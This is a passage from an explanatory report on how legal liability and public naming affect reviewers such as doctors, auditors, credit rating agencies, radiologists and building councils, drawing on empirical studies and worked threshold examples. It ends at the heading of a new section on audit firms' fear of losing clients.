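If insurers pay the damages, something else must explain why doctors react. Lost time explains only a small part of the reaction. Carroll and colleagues cite an estimate that a doctor loses between 2.7 and 5 days of work to a claim, but the Florida doctors cut back by the equivalent of about 40 shifts over two years.

Anxiety probably explains more of the change in doctors' behaviour. In Florida, patient numbers fell by 10.2% among doctors whose claims lasted longer and by only 2.1% among those whose claims ended early, although that gap could just about be due to chance. In Taiwan, according to *A 12-year analysis of closed medical malpractice claims*, courts cleared the clinicians in 85.9% of cases, but this took 4.7 years on average. Because even doctors who win can face years of worry, avoiding a claim matters much more to them than winning one.

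Fang and colleagues found the clearest sign that fear alone can change how doctors work. The Chinese doctors they studied reacted far more strongly to a non-fatal assault on a colleague than to a lawsuit. An assault doesn't make other doctors legally liable, and it gives them no information about the quality of their care.

Doctors' own accounts support this, though they are weaker evidence. In a British survey, *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise* (2015), 84.7% of doctors with a recent complaint said it had changed how they practised (reported in The Hospitalist's *What is the impact of complaints on doctors' psychological welfare and health?*). Only about one in twelve of the doctors invited completed the survey, and those upset by a complaint may have been more likely to respond. In interviews with UK physiotherapists about lawsuits over a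 rare spinal emergency, one who had been through a lawsuit said "I scan everybody" (*The lived experiences of UK physiotherapists involved in Cauda Equina Syndrome litigation*).

Some doctors worry about money despite their insurance. *Self-Insuring against Liability Risk* (Helland, Jena and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors invested 13% more in their homes in states where the law fully protects home equity from creditors. Those doctors seem to be guarding against an award larger than their insurance covers, though such awards are rare. *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues, 2010) suggests that doctors overestimate the risk of a lawsuit, as people tend to do with events they dread.

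Damage to a doctor's reputation is harder to measure, but it shows in where doctors work. Studdert and colleagues found that the odds of moving into solo practice were more than twice as high for doctors with five or more paid claims as for doctors with none. Some may have felt that colleagues no longer respected them, and hospitals or group practices may have dropped others. Working alone could make matters worse, because a solo doctor has fewer colleagues to ask for advice.

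Of the doctors with five or more paid claims, though, 92.8% carried on practising. Doctors may also react less to an accusation if they have faced claims before. In Florida, doctors with more than one paid claim saw about as many patients after an accusation as before, while the other accused doctors saw 9.9% fewer. If that pattern holds elsewhere, accusations have the least effect on the workloads of doctors with the worst records.

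## When does liability make reviewers cautious instead of careful?

Liability tends to make reviewers cautious when a false alarm does them little harm and flagging more work is easier than checking it better. Doctors who order tests show the clearest signs of this, and credit rating agencies show some. American radiologists say that fear of lawsuits makes them call back more women after breast scans, but their records don't confirm it. A little more caution may improve auditing, because clients press auditors not to give warnings.

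### Two ways to catch more faults

A reviewer can catch more faults by getting better at telling bad work from good. The alternative is to lower the threshold, which is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags something. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 files are bad, and that a reviewer at first catches 35 of them and wrongly flags 95 sound ones:

| | Bad files caught (of 50) | Sound files wrongly flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
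|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Lower threshold, same skill | 42 | 200 | 17% |
| More care | 42 | 95 | 31% |

Both changes cut misses from 15 to 8, but the lower threshold adds 105 false alarms, or 15 for every extra bad file caught. Counting only misses would hide this difference. Defensive conservatism occurs when reviewers flag more work to avoid blame without getting better at telling good work from bad.

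A reviewer's threshold for flagging a file depends on how much the reviewer loses from each kind of error. If the reviewer loses *M* from a miss and *F* from a false alarm, and the chance that a file is bad is *p*, the expected loss is *pM* from passing the file and (1 − *p*)*F* from flagging it. Flagging has the lower expected loss when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the loss from a miss is nine times the loss from a false alarm, the reviewer will flag any file with more than a 10% chance of being bad. If a new law then doubles the loss from a miss, the threshold falls to about 5%, even if the reviewer spends no more time on any file.

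The same law also gives the reviewer a reason to check more carefully. But careful checking is expensive (ten extra hours cost $2,000 in the earlier example), while flagging a doubtful file may take a minute.

### Why misses bring more blame

When a reviewer misses a problem, someone usually suffers a loss and has reason to ask who should have prevented it. A patient whose doctor overlooks a tumour will probably find out eventually. But if a doctor orders an unnecessary second scan, the patient learns that she is healthy and is more likely to feel relieved than to sue. False alarms are also harder to discover. If a council rejects a sound design, it doesn't get built, and no one finds out that it would have stood.

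Joann Elmore, who has studied radiologists' fear of lawsuits for many years, says in DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* that failure to detect breast cancer has been the leading cause of malpractice suits.

False alarms can do considerable harm to some of the reviewers who raise them. According to an article in the Journal of Accountancy, wrongly predicting a bankruptcy could damage an auditor's reputation, and the client may also leave. A hospital doctor who orders an unnecessary scan faces no comparable risk. The same increase in liability should therefore produce more excess caution in medicine than in auditing.

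### Going-concern warnings as protection

Auditors seem to gain some protection from lawsuits when they warn about a struggling client. Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?*, found that auditors with a higher risk of litigation gave more warnings, and that a warning made investors less likely to sue the auditor. They estimated both effects together because, in a simple comparison, companies with warnings could face more lawsuits even if each warning made one less likely.

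When investors sued anyway, auditors who had given a warning were less likely to pay a settlement above $2 million. The results for dismissals and smaller settlements were less clear, according to W. P. Carey Magazine's *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013). The researchers began with 1,211 companies that had faced class actions between 1986 and 2009, but only 147 were in financial distress and met their other conditions. That is a small sample for separating two opposing effects.

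The protection a warning gives an auditor against lawsuits probably doesn't depend on how thoroughly the auditor checked the company. Investors who read the warning knew about the risk, whether the auditor spent weeks on the company's cash flow or glanced at its losses. Auditors therefore have a reason to issue more warnings even if they do no extra checking.

These warnings do not predict failure very accurately. In Chang's study of distressed Taiwanese companies, partners who had not been sued gave about 415 warnings, and only 43 of them were followed by a bankruptcy within a year. Even that figure may overstate the auditors' accuracy, because a warning can lead investors to sell and creditors to withdraw, and a company that would have survived may then fail.

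Chang's figures also show that the share of correct warnings can fall while auditors improve. After a lawsuit, the partners caught more of the failures and gave slightly fewer false alarms. But the share of their warnings that came true fell from about 13% to 10%, because far fewer of their clients failed. A falling share of correct warnings is therefore good evidence of a lower threshold for warning only if the number of real faults has stayed about the same.

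### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many people blamed the 2008 crisis partly on the agencies' inflated ratings of complex financial products. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act increased the agencies' liability for inaccurate ratings and made it easier for the SEC to bring claims against them.

The Dodd-Frank Act could have led rating agencies to research borrowers more thoroughly, or just to give lower ratings, since it punishes ratings that are too high far more than ratings that are too low. Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested both possibilities on American corporate bonds rated between 2006 and 2012. After the Act, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade (speculative) were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, which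 they defined as such a rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. If 10% of bonds had carried a false warning before the Act, about 17% would have afterwards.

This definition of a false warning is crude. Even among low-rated bonds, few default in any one year, so almost any general lowering of ratings will produce more false warnings. Investors' reactions are more informative. Before the Act, a downgrade reduced a bond's price by about 1.0% and the company's share price by 2.5%. Afterwards, it reduced them by only 0.7% and 1.2%, which suggests that investors learned less from each downgrade.

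The financial crisis could also explain that change, since frightened investors may have reacted more strongly to bad news before 2010. Dimitrov and colleagues partly address this by comparing industries. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, have more reputation to protect where their rival Fitch has a small market share. In the quarter of industries where Fitch's share was smallest, the odds of a false warning were more than eight times as high after the Act as before. It isn't obvious why the end of the crisis would have had its largest effect in those industries.

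*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, found instead that rating changes gave investors more information after the Act, except where the asset was highly complex. Agencies may have checked more carefully where checking was fairly easy. That doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, though, because Dimitrov and colleagues found that downgrades became less informative for corporate bonds, which are mostly simpler than the products that failed in 2008.

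*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's gave American state governments higher ratings and fewer downgrades after the Act. States' finances were recovering from a recession, which may fully explain the change. Still, the agency didn't become more pessimistic about every borrower.

Where agencies did become too pessimistic, borrowers seem to have suffered. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. After the Act, the low-rated companies significantly reduced their borrowing and investment, apparently because a further downgrade would have been so expensive. A company that cancels a planned factory for this reason has no obvious claim against the rating agency.

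### Extra scans and tests

The results from the Shenzhen hospitals roughly match the lower-threshold row of the table. Kim and Li found that the hospitals did more MRI scans after lawsuits. The extra scans mostly found nothing, so the share of scans that revealed a problem fell by 3.4 percentage points. Healthier patients probably don't explain the fall, because the number of scans that found a problem should then have dropped noticeably, and it did not. The hospitals did not change their use of X-rays or CT scans, which are cheaper and more common, perhaps because doctors already ordered those freely.

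The study's results on compensation payments are less convincing. For every 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a hospital had to pay, it carried out about 18 more MRI scans every three months. But the same analysis shows 71 more scans that found a problem and 29 more that did not, and 18 extra scans can't produce 100 extra results. Those figures would also mean that most of the extra results were useful, which contradicts the main finding. Kim and Li estimate that losing lawsuits leads to $1.2 billion of extra MRI scans a year across China, but they extrapolate from one city.

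In Shenzhen the hospital, rather than the doctor, bears most of the liability. Sage and Underhill favour this arrangement, and one hope is that protecting individual doctors would reduce defensive medicine. Kim and Li's main result suggests that the arrangement does not eliminate it.

An experiment can rule out differences between patients. In *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, Daniels and Marneffe (2023) showed filmed consultations to 85 Belgian gynaecologists and orthopaedic surgeons. Each doctor watched four cases and chose treatments from a list. Each film had two versions, one in which the patient asked neutral questions and one in which she was distrustful and demanded guarantees. In a case about a woman who had had a caesarean, for instance, the distrustful patient asked whether the doctor had any experience of such situations. The patient's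 symptoms and medical history, and everything the doctor in the film said, were identical in both versions.

Doctors who thought they were at high risk of a lawsuit chose medically unnecessary tests and operations 17 percentage points more often. Better diagnosis can't explain this, because the distrustful patients gave no additional medical information. However, the doctors also rated those patients as considerably more anxious, so some of them may have wanted to reassure the patient rather than protect themselves. The patients were also actors, so the doctors' choices had no real consequences.

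A court ruling in Taiwan had a similar effect on the care of real patients. *Increased Perception of Malpractice Liability and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* found that the obstetricians most exposed to liability ordered more laboratory tests after the ruling. They did not perform more caesareans, and rates of preventable complications, emergency visits after delivery and readmissions did not change consistently.

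Pathologists are closer to pure reviewers, because they examine tissue samples and report what they find. The review *Why clinicians overtest* describes a study by Sanabria and colleagues in which pathologists who worried about lawsuits tended to need less evidence before they called a tumour malignant or indeterminate. The worried pathologists may also be cautious people who would do this without any threat of lawsuits. Of the 65 articles in the review, 34 named fear of litigation as a cause of unnecessary testing, but several others concluded that it was not a major cause.

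### Breast screening

Mammography, which uses X-rays to look for breast cancer, should provide a clear test of liability's effect, because a radiologist either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests, and missed cancers often come to light later. In 2005, Elmore and colleagues compared radiologists' survey answers with their actual recall rates in three American states. In the survey, 72% of the radiologists said that concern about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased the number of further scans they recommended, and 59% said the same about biopsies, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*.

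The radiologists' records didn't match what they said. Recall rates among the 124 radiologists ranged from 1.8% to 26.2%, but radiologists who worried more about lawsuits did not recall more women. Those who had faced a claim unrelated to mammography recalled 8.9% of women, compared with 11.2% among those who had never faced any claim, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits increased recalls.

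Elmore's group offered two explanations. Radiologists may overestimate how much the fear of lawsuits affects them, or nearly all of them may practise defensively, including those who have never been sued. Elmore gave some support for the second in a follow-up interview, AuntMinnie's *Part II*, saying that every radiologist had chosen one of the two most concerned answers on a five-point scale. The study therefore couldn't measure the effect of fear, because it had no unconcerned radiologists for comparison.

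Comparisons between countries avoid that difficulty but have others. North American screening programmes labelled a higher percentage of mammograms abnormal than programmes elsewhere, without diagnosing more breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice fears may initiate more false-positive mammograms in North America*. A lower threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal could explain this, but so could differences in the women screened, the procedures and the definition of an abnormal mammogram. Elmore said only that she suspected malpractice concerns were contributing.

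Later work suggests that skill affects recall rates more than fear of lawsuits does. *Radiologist experience may affect screening mammography recall rate*, in Diagnostic Imaging, describes a study of 61,198 screening examinations in which radiologists recalled 9.3% of women. Radiologists with less than ten years' experience, and those who read fewer than 1,250 mammograms a year, were more likely to recall a woman, but concern about malpractice made no significant difference. A radiologist who finds it hard to tell a harmless shadow from a tumour will recall more women whatever the liability rules are, so more practice might reduce false alarms better than a change in liability.

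Radiologists greatly overestimate their legal risk. In 2002 they put their chance of being sued within five years at 41%, but only 8% had faced a claim in the previous five, according to DOTmed. By 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%. Their value of *M* in the threshold formula was therefore several times too high. If fear of lawsuits raises recall rates, telling radiologists their actual risk could lower those rates without any new law.

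### New Zealand's building councils

In New Zealand, one of 69 building consent authorities, most of them local councils, has to approve the plans before most building work can begin. The authorities also inspect the work. Courts apply joint and several liability, which falls heavily on councils because builders often have few assets left by the time a defect appears, whereas a council can always pay.

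Suppose a house needs $500,000 of repairs and the council is 20% at fault for missing the defect. If the builder is bankrupt, the council pays the full $500,000. Because a slight lapse can cost as much as a serious one, an inspector has good reason to ask for one more document or test. Chris Penk, then the building minister, said in the National Party's *Building reforms deliver consumer protections* (2025) that councils can hesitate to approve projects for fear of being liable for everything.

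The New Zealand government announced in August 2025 that it would replace this rule with proportionate liability, under which the council in the example would pay only its own $100,000. The *Building Amendment Bill* would also require a warranty on most residential work worth $100,000 or more, and insurance for architects and engineers, because homeowners could no longer recover a bankrupt builder's share from the council. The Bill passed its first reading on 2 July 2026. If it becomes law, the new rule will cover only building consents issued at least a year later, so it will take several more years to learn how councils respond.

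In this example, the reform would cut what the council stands to lose from each missed defect by four fifths. That weakens its reason to refuse sound buildings and, equally, its reason to look for defects. The law firm Gallaway Cook Allan warns that councils may have less incentive to assess plans and inspect buildings rigorously.

Currie and MacLeod found, somewhat reassuringly, that complications in childbirth fell after American states limited joint and several liability. But the doctor and the hospital were usually both insured. In New Zealand the party most at fault has often disappeared, so making the council pay less does not automatically make the builder pay more. Much will depend on whether the companies that sell the new warranties check builders before covering them.

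There is also little public evidence of how much excess caution the present rule causes. To measure it, someone would have to review a sample of the plans that councils had rejected or sent back and count how many were sound. The inspection figures are encouraging, but they measure speed rather than strictness. In the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), Penk's successor reported that authorities had completed 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days between April and June 2026, a year after the government introduced targets. Councils performed well, and may have improved, while joint and several liability was still in force. These targets give councils a reason to avoid delay, which raises *F* in the threshold formula without lowering *M*.

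### Turning work away and writing for the court

Reviewers can also avoid blame by refusing risky work. In the example of the 1,000 files, suppose the reviewer turns away the 100 that look most dangerous, including 20 of the bad ones. If the reviewer still catches 70% of the bad files that remain, 9 get through instead of 15. The reviewer's record has improved, but nobody has checked the 20 bad files that were turned away.

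Chinese doctors turned away high-risk patients after their hospitals faced lawsuits, and the Big Four accepted more risky clients once the *StoneRidge* ruling had reduced their exposure to liability. AHRQ's *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms* reports that one in three radiologists in Elmore's survey had considered giving up mammography because of lawsuits. *Auditors liability conundrum* (2008), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, argues that the risk of having to pay other culprits' share of the damages also deters firms from entering the market for large audits.

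A reviewer's refusal can help the people who need a check. If the radiologists who gave up mammography were those who read few scans a year, their patients might end up with someone better at reading them. That benefit disappears if the remaining radiologists can't keep up and women wait longer for screening.

Clinicians also protect themselves with paperwork. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies, only one of them American, based mainly on interviews with doctors, midwives and nurses. These clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other change, and far more often than any particular treatment. One midwife in New Zealand described writing "screeds and screeds to cover yourself". Many felt that this took time away from patient care, especially emotional support.

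In the deterrence model, a record written for a future court reduces *q*, the chance that a miss leads to a successful claim, but not the chance of a miss. It may even make a miss more likely if writing it takes time away from checking. Some of these records do help the next doctor or make the writer think again. Lawsuits are only partly responsible for this record-keeping, because the clinicians also blamed government targets and quality assessments.

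Lorenc and colleagues doubt that fear of litigation explains as much unnecessary treatment as people suppose. Many clinicians said defensive medicine was everywhere, but few could name specific decisions it had changed, apart from caesareans and monitoring babies during labour. They often described a fear of harming the patient, which would lead to extra tests even if nobody could sue.

### Caution that is worth its cost

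In the 1,000-file example, lowering the threshold caught seven more bad files but added 105 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a cancer screen, where a false alarm may mean an hour in a clinic and a few anxious days, many people would accept far more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Even the Shenzhen hospitals may not have been scanning too much. In the group of 21 hospitals for which Kim and Li give an average, about 88% of MRI scans found something, so doctors there may have been reserving scans for patients who were almost certainly ill.

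Whether more caution helps also depends on how cautious reviewers were before. An auditor's client pays the fee and doesn't want a going-concern warning, so without a legal threat auditors would probably give too few. Kaplan takes this view, and told W. P. Carey Magazine that the law encourages auditors to "do the right thing". Borrowers likewise pay for most credit ratings and prefer high ones. If ratings were inflated before 2010, some of the later fall was a correction, although investors' weaker reactions to downgrades suggest that correction doesn't explain the whole fall.

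Doctors face less pressure to limit testing, because insurers pay for most tests, patients often welcome them, and a hospital may earn money from each one. Liability gives doctors another reason to order tests, which may be why immunity from lawsuits reduced spending in American military hospitals without measurable harm to patients.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. A recalled woman has a second test, which usually settles the question. If a second reviewer could sort the 242 flagged files cheaply and accurately, the lower threshold would catch as many bad files as extra care would, and few sound files would stay flagged. Investors and lenders act on a published going-concern warning or a downgrade without any such second check, so a false alarm does harm immediately.

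## Do audits improve when the responsible partner must be named?

Requiring audit firms to name the partner who led an audit seems to do little to improve audits, at least in the first few years. Several studies found better audits after a naming rule took effect, but most of the studies that also followed similar companies not covered by the rule found no change. Britain is the main exception, but its rule came in during the financial crisis. Investors make some use of the names, mainly when one of a partner's other clients has to correct its accounts.

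### Signatures, printed names and separate filings

An audit report carries the name of the audit firm. Naming rules also identify the engagement partner, in one of several ways:

| Form | Example | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Britain, for financial years ending in April 2009 or later | The partner's own signature on the report |
| Two signatures | Taiwan, since 1983 | The signatures of two partners |
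| Printed name | Canadian companies without a US listing | The partner's name in the report |
| Permit number | Quebec, since December 2008 | A number in the report that identifies the partner |
| Separate filing | United States, since 31 January 2017 | The firm's name in the report, and the partner's name in a public database |

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) explains how the American naming rule works. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name. The firm then has 35 days to send the PCAOB Form AP, which names the partner and goes into a searchable database. Each partner has a ten-digit number, and a firm that hires a partner from a competitor must also list the partner's old numbers, so anyone can follow a partner's record from firm to firm.

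The PCAOB spent more than six years choosing this design. In 2009 it suggested that partners sign their own names, because "the act of signing itself" might make them feel more accountable. Investor groups supported the idea. The large audit firms replied that partners already answered to their colleagues, inspectors and the courts, and that naming one person would misrepresent the work of a team.

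The firms also worried about lawsuits. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over errors in the documents for a public offering, and Section 7 requires the consent of experts named in those documents. Both might have applied to a partner named in the audit report. The PCAOB still proposed printing the name in the report in 2011 and 2013, but then settled on a separate form, Form AP. *PCAOB Adopts Audit Engagement Partner Disclosure* (2016), a post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, reports that the PCAOB believed naming the partner there would not create these problems, and calls the form a likely necessary compromise. Investors generally accepted it as second best.

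### Why naming might make a partner more careful

The American rule is supposed to work mainly through reputation. Suppose a bad audit costs a firm $10 million in lost business, and its 100 partners share the loss equally. The partner who led the audit loses $100,000, the same as colleagues who had nothing to do with it. If clients know who led the audit, they can avoid that partner in particular, who then has much more to lose.

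Naming partners makes sense only if a partner's record helps predict their future work, and it seems to. *Does the identity of engagement partners matter?* reports that some partners repeatedly miss problems and others repeatedly raise false alarms, and that both habits extend to their other clients. The PCAOB has found that audit quality varies within firms, so it already uses partners' histories to help choose which audits to inspect.

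Naming could also make firms choose the partner in charge more carefully. The PCAOB had penalised firms for giving a listed company's audit to a partner without the necessary competence. A firm may hesitate to do that if outsiders can look up the partner's experience.

Signing a report might affect partners psychologically in a way that being named in a filing does not. King, Davis and Mintchik (2012), in *Mandatory Disclosure of the Engagement Partner's Identity*, argued that the theory behind this effect applies only when partners sign the report themselves. They also suggested that accountability helps only up to a point, and that American partners may already have reached that point.

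Naming partners could expose them to more lawsuits, but the PCAOB designed Form AP to avoid this. The American results therefore test the effect of publicity much more than that of legal liability.

### Britain and the Netherlands

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) reports the most encouraging results. It compares British companies' accounts in the last year before partners had to sign with those in the first year afterwards. Unusual accruals fell significantly, and fewer companies reported profits that just reached a target, which can be a sign of manipulation. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they object to some part of the accounts, and charged higher fees. Comparing British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe gave generally similar results.

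Requiring a signature had a surprisingly large effect on accruals, equivalent to about 4% of a company's assets, or £40 million for a company with £1 billion in assets.

The financial crisis could explain much of this. For companies whose financial year ends in December, 2008 was the last year without a signature and 2009 the first with one. Many companies wrote down their assets in 2008, and the usual formulas can count a large write-down as an unusual accrual. Accruals would then have looked more normal in 2009 even without signatures. A deep recession also leaves more companies in trouble, which could explain the extra qualified reports. The higher fees are harder to explain, because struggling clients tend to bargain, although auditors may have charged more for the added risk.

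Comparing British companies with foreign ones solves this problem only if the crisis affected them in the same way and at the same time. With one year of data on each side of the change, a difference of a few months in when the crisis hit could distort the result. Other parts of Britain's Companies Act also took effect around the time of the change.

Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, studied the two years before and the two years after Britain required audit partners to sign audit reports. The comparison companies were in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years. After the rule, more analysts followed British companies, and their profit forecasts became more accurate and closer to each other. Liu attributes part of this to better audits. But profits are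 easier to forecast when the economy settles down, so the result depends on whether Britain recovered at the same pace as the other three countries.

The Netherlands required partners to sign before Britain did, so British audits from the years in between can serve as a comparison. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits after the change with those British audits and with earlier Dutch ones. The rule was a real change for the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partner signatures. They found no substantial change on any of several measures of audit quality, and calculated that their data would probably have revealed an effect large enough to matter economically.

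Britain and the Netherlands have similar legal and accounting environments, so a signature seems unlikely to greatly improve audits in Britain but have no effect in the Netherlands. The crisis seems a better explanation for at least part of the difference.

### The first year of Form AP

American studies of the same rule, in the same year, reached opposite conclusions. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the first year of Form AP, and that auditors finished sooner. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found little change that they could attribute to the rule. (Chan Li worked on both this study and the British one.)

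The two studies disagree mainly because they made different comparisons. Burke and colleagues compared the first year of the rule with the year before. When Cunningham and colleagues did the same, with between 2,203 and 3,226 companies depending on the measure, they also found smaller unusual accruals and higher fees. The estimated risk of misstatement, calculated from companies' finances, was lower too. But auditors seemed to make more mistakes in their opinions on companies' internal controls.

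Cunningham and colleagues then checked whether the same things had happened where the rule changed nothing. Their first comparison group was 167 large companies that had already published the partner's name in material from their 2016 shareholders' meetings. If naming improves audits, audits should have improved more at companies naming their partners for the first time. The second group was companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule began, and the third was British companies, whose audit partners had been signing since 2009.

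Most of the apparent effects then disappeared. On eight of nine measures of quality, companies newly covered by the rule did no better than the first two groups. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named the partner, but not relative to either of the other groups. Burke and colleagues had probably measured changes that were happening across the market anyway.

The ninth measure was how much faster companies recorded bad news than good news, and the gap grew after the rule. This might be a real effect, since it appeared in comparisons with both American groups. But one significant result out of nine could well be luck, and accounting researchers disagree about whether this measure works. Recording losses sooner could reflect caution as easily as diligence.

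The results do not rule out a small effect on the other measures. For unusual accruals, the margin of error runs from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. That excludes an improvement as large as the British one, but not a fall of 1%, which would still be worthwhile. Accruals did fall among clients with weak internal controls and among those at high risk of a lawsuit, where a partner has the most to fear from a mistake. But Cunningham and colleagues tested eleven such characteristics, and the pattern did not hold across their other measures of quality.

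The comparison groups have faults too. Partners named only at shareholders' meetings may also have felt more exposed after the rule, because a name in a recording is harder to find than one in a database. Partners who signed reports just before the deadline knew they would soon be named. If they had already become more careful, the comparison would understate the rule's effect. Cunningham and colleagues looked for such early reactions and still reached the same conclusion.

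A more serious limitation is that they studied only the first year. Errors take a long time to surface, and restatements come an average of 786 days after the misstated period begins. The Form AP database was also new in 2017, so nobody could use it to look up a partner's record, and any benefit that depends on a visible record would have come later.

Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, found that under the American rule companies had smaller unusual accruals and auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls. The study is another before-and-after comparison of American companies, so it doesn't settle the argument. The finding about internal controls might fit with the extra mistakes that Cunningham and colleagues found, because an auditor who reports more weaknesses will catch more real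 ones but may also report some that don't exist.

### Canada and Taiwan

Canada is a fairer test because its naming rules took effect at different times for different companies. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, studied three of these rules over ten years. Auditors in Quebec had to put a permit number in their reports from December 2008. Form AP later applied to Canadian companies also listed in the United States, and a rule requiring the partner's name in the report applied to those that were not.

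Quebec's rule began during the financial crisis, like Britain's. But the comparison companies were in other Canadian provinces, which had the same national economy and nearly all the same audit rules. Bédard and colleagues also followed the Quebec companies long enough to look for a delayed effect, and included restatements among their eight measures of quality.

They ran four tests, one for the early effect of each format and one for the long-term effect of the permit number. Each test used eight measures, which gave 32 results. Only three were statistically significant, all suggesting better audits. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 32 at the usual 5% threshold, or about three at a looser 10% threshold.

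The Canadian study weakens two common explanations for the American result. Canadian auditors work under less legal and regulatory pressure than American ones, so they should have had more room to improve. The study also covers names printed in the audit report itself, which investors had wanted in the United States. But it can't rule out a slow effect from printed names, because its long-term test covered only permit numbers, which few investors are likely to look up.

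Taiwan's rule raises the separate question of whether two named partners are better than one. Lin and Duh, in *The Effect of the Dual-Signature Requirement on Audit Quality*, give several reasons why they might be: two partners have more to lose between them, may notice different things, and are harder for a client to win over. Suppose each partner alone would find 70% of serious errors. Checking independently, they would together find 91%, but if the second trusts the first instead of checking, they would still find only 70%, and each could blame the other for a miss.

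Lin and Duh measure quality by how often auditors issue a modified opinion, which can't distinguish better checking from extra caution. Taiwan's rule also doesn't test the effect of naming, because a partner who signs alone is named too.

### Could naming make audits worse?

Carcello and Santore (2015) argue in *Engagement Partner Identification* that a named partner may become too cautious. In their model, partners who must be identified gather more evidence and report more conservatively than their firm would like. This is because a scandal could end the named partner's career, while the firm may lose a client, whose fees all the partners share, over an unnecessary warning. Carcello and Santore expect a stronger effect at large firms and conclude that naming would probably leave partners and firms worse off.

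Investors might still gain, because a firm that wants to keep its clients may prefer fewer warnings than investors do. The model leaves open whether society as a whole would benefit. The higher fees and more qualified reports in Britain fit the model's prediction, but better auditing or the recession could also explain them.

In Lee and Levine's (2020) model, from *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, naming partners makes them try harder but may give the firm less reason to maintain its own quality control. Suppose partners miss 10% of serious errors and a second review inside the firm catches half of those, so that 5% get through. If naming cuts the partners' misses to 8% but the firm lets its review weaken so that it catches only a quarter, 6% get through. Whether naming helps or harms audit quality in the model depends on how closely regulators supervise audits.

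Experiments don't clearly support the fear that naming partners makes them too cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors under more pressure to justify themselves made more conservative judgments and did more work, which raised costs without necessarily making the audit more effective. But according to Dao and colleagues, a 2017 experiment by Cianci and co-authors found that naming or signature rules made audit partners' judgments about write-downs more aggressive, which usually means accepting smaller losses. This may be because clients can see the names too, and a partner known for strictness may find it harder to win work.

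### Do investors use the names?

At first, investors seemed to ignore the partners' names. Doxey, Lawson and co-authors found no significant market reaction when Form AP filings appeared on the PCAOB's website. That isn't surprising, because investors can learn little about an audit from an unfamiliar name.

Knowing the partner's name is more useful to investors when one of that partner's clients has to correct its accounts. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson summarise their study of such restatements in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). When one client announced a restatement, the share prices of the partner's other clients did worse than those of other companies affected by the news, by 0.86 percentage points on average. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a relative loss of $8.6 million. The reaction was larger when the restatement was more severe, and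 clearer for small, risky or less profitable clients.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of sharing an audit partner with a company that issued a restatement from the effects of other links, such as sharing an industry or an audit firm. But a partner's clients may also share an office and junior staff, so investors could be reacting to more than the partner's record. An experiment by Lambert and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, avoids that problem. Participants were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner was linked to a restatement at another company.

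These findings show that a partner's mistake can now cost other clients money, which gives those clients a reason to ask for a different partner. They don't show that partners check more carefully as a result. A stronger test would follow partners after a client's restatement to see whether their other audits improve more when their names are public.

Naming partners can also reveal conflicts of interest. Australia has required firms to identify audit partners since the 1970s. According to CPA Practice Advisor, Gary Monroe and three colleagues studied networks there that connect partners to the directors who oversee the audit, and found that audit quality was significantly lower where such connections existed. Investors could not trace these networks without knowing who led each audit.

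In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a plan to give American investors more information about each audit by adding measures of how firms carry out their audits to Form AP and to a new form for whole firms, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm Reporting Standards* reports. The PCAOB withdrew the plan in February 2025. The naming rule appears to remain in force, since the recently completed changes and new proposals in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, as of November 2026, concern other matters, including firms' quality control.

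## Does the fear of losing clients keep audit firms careful?

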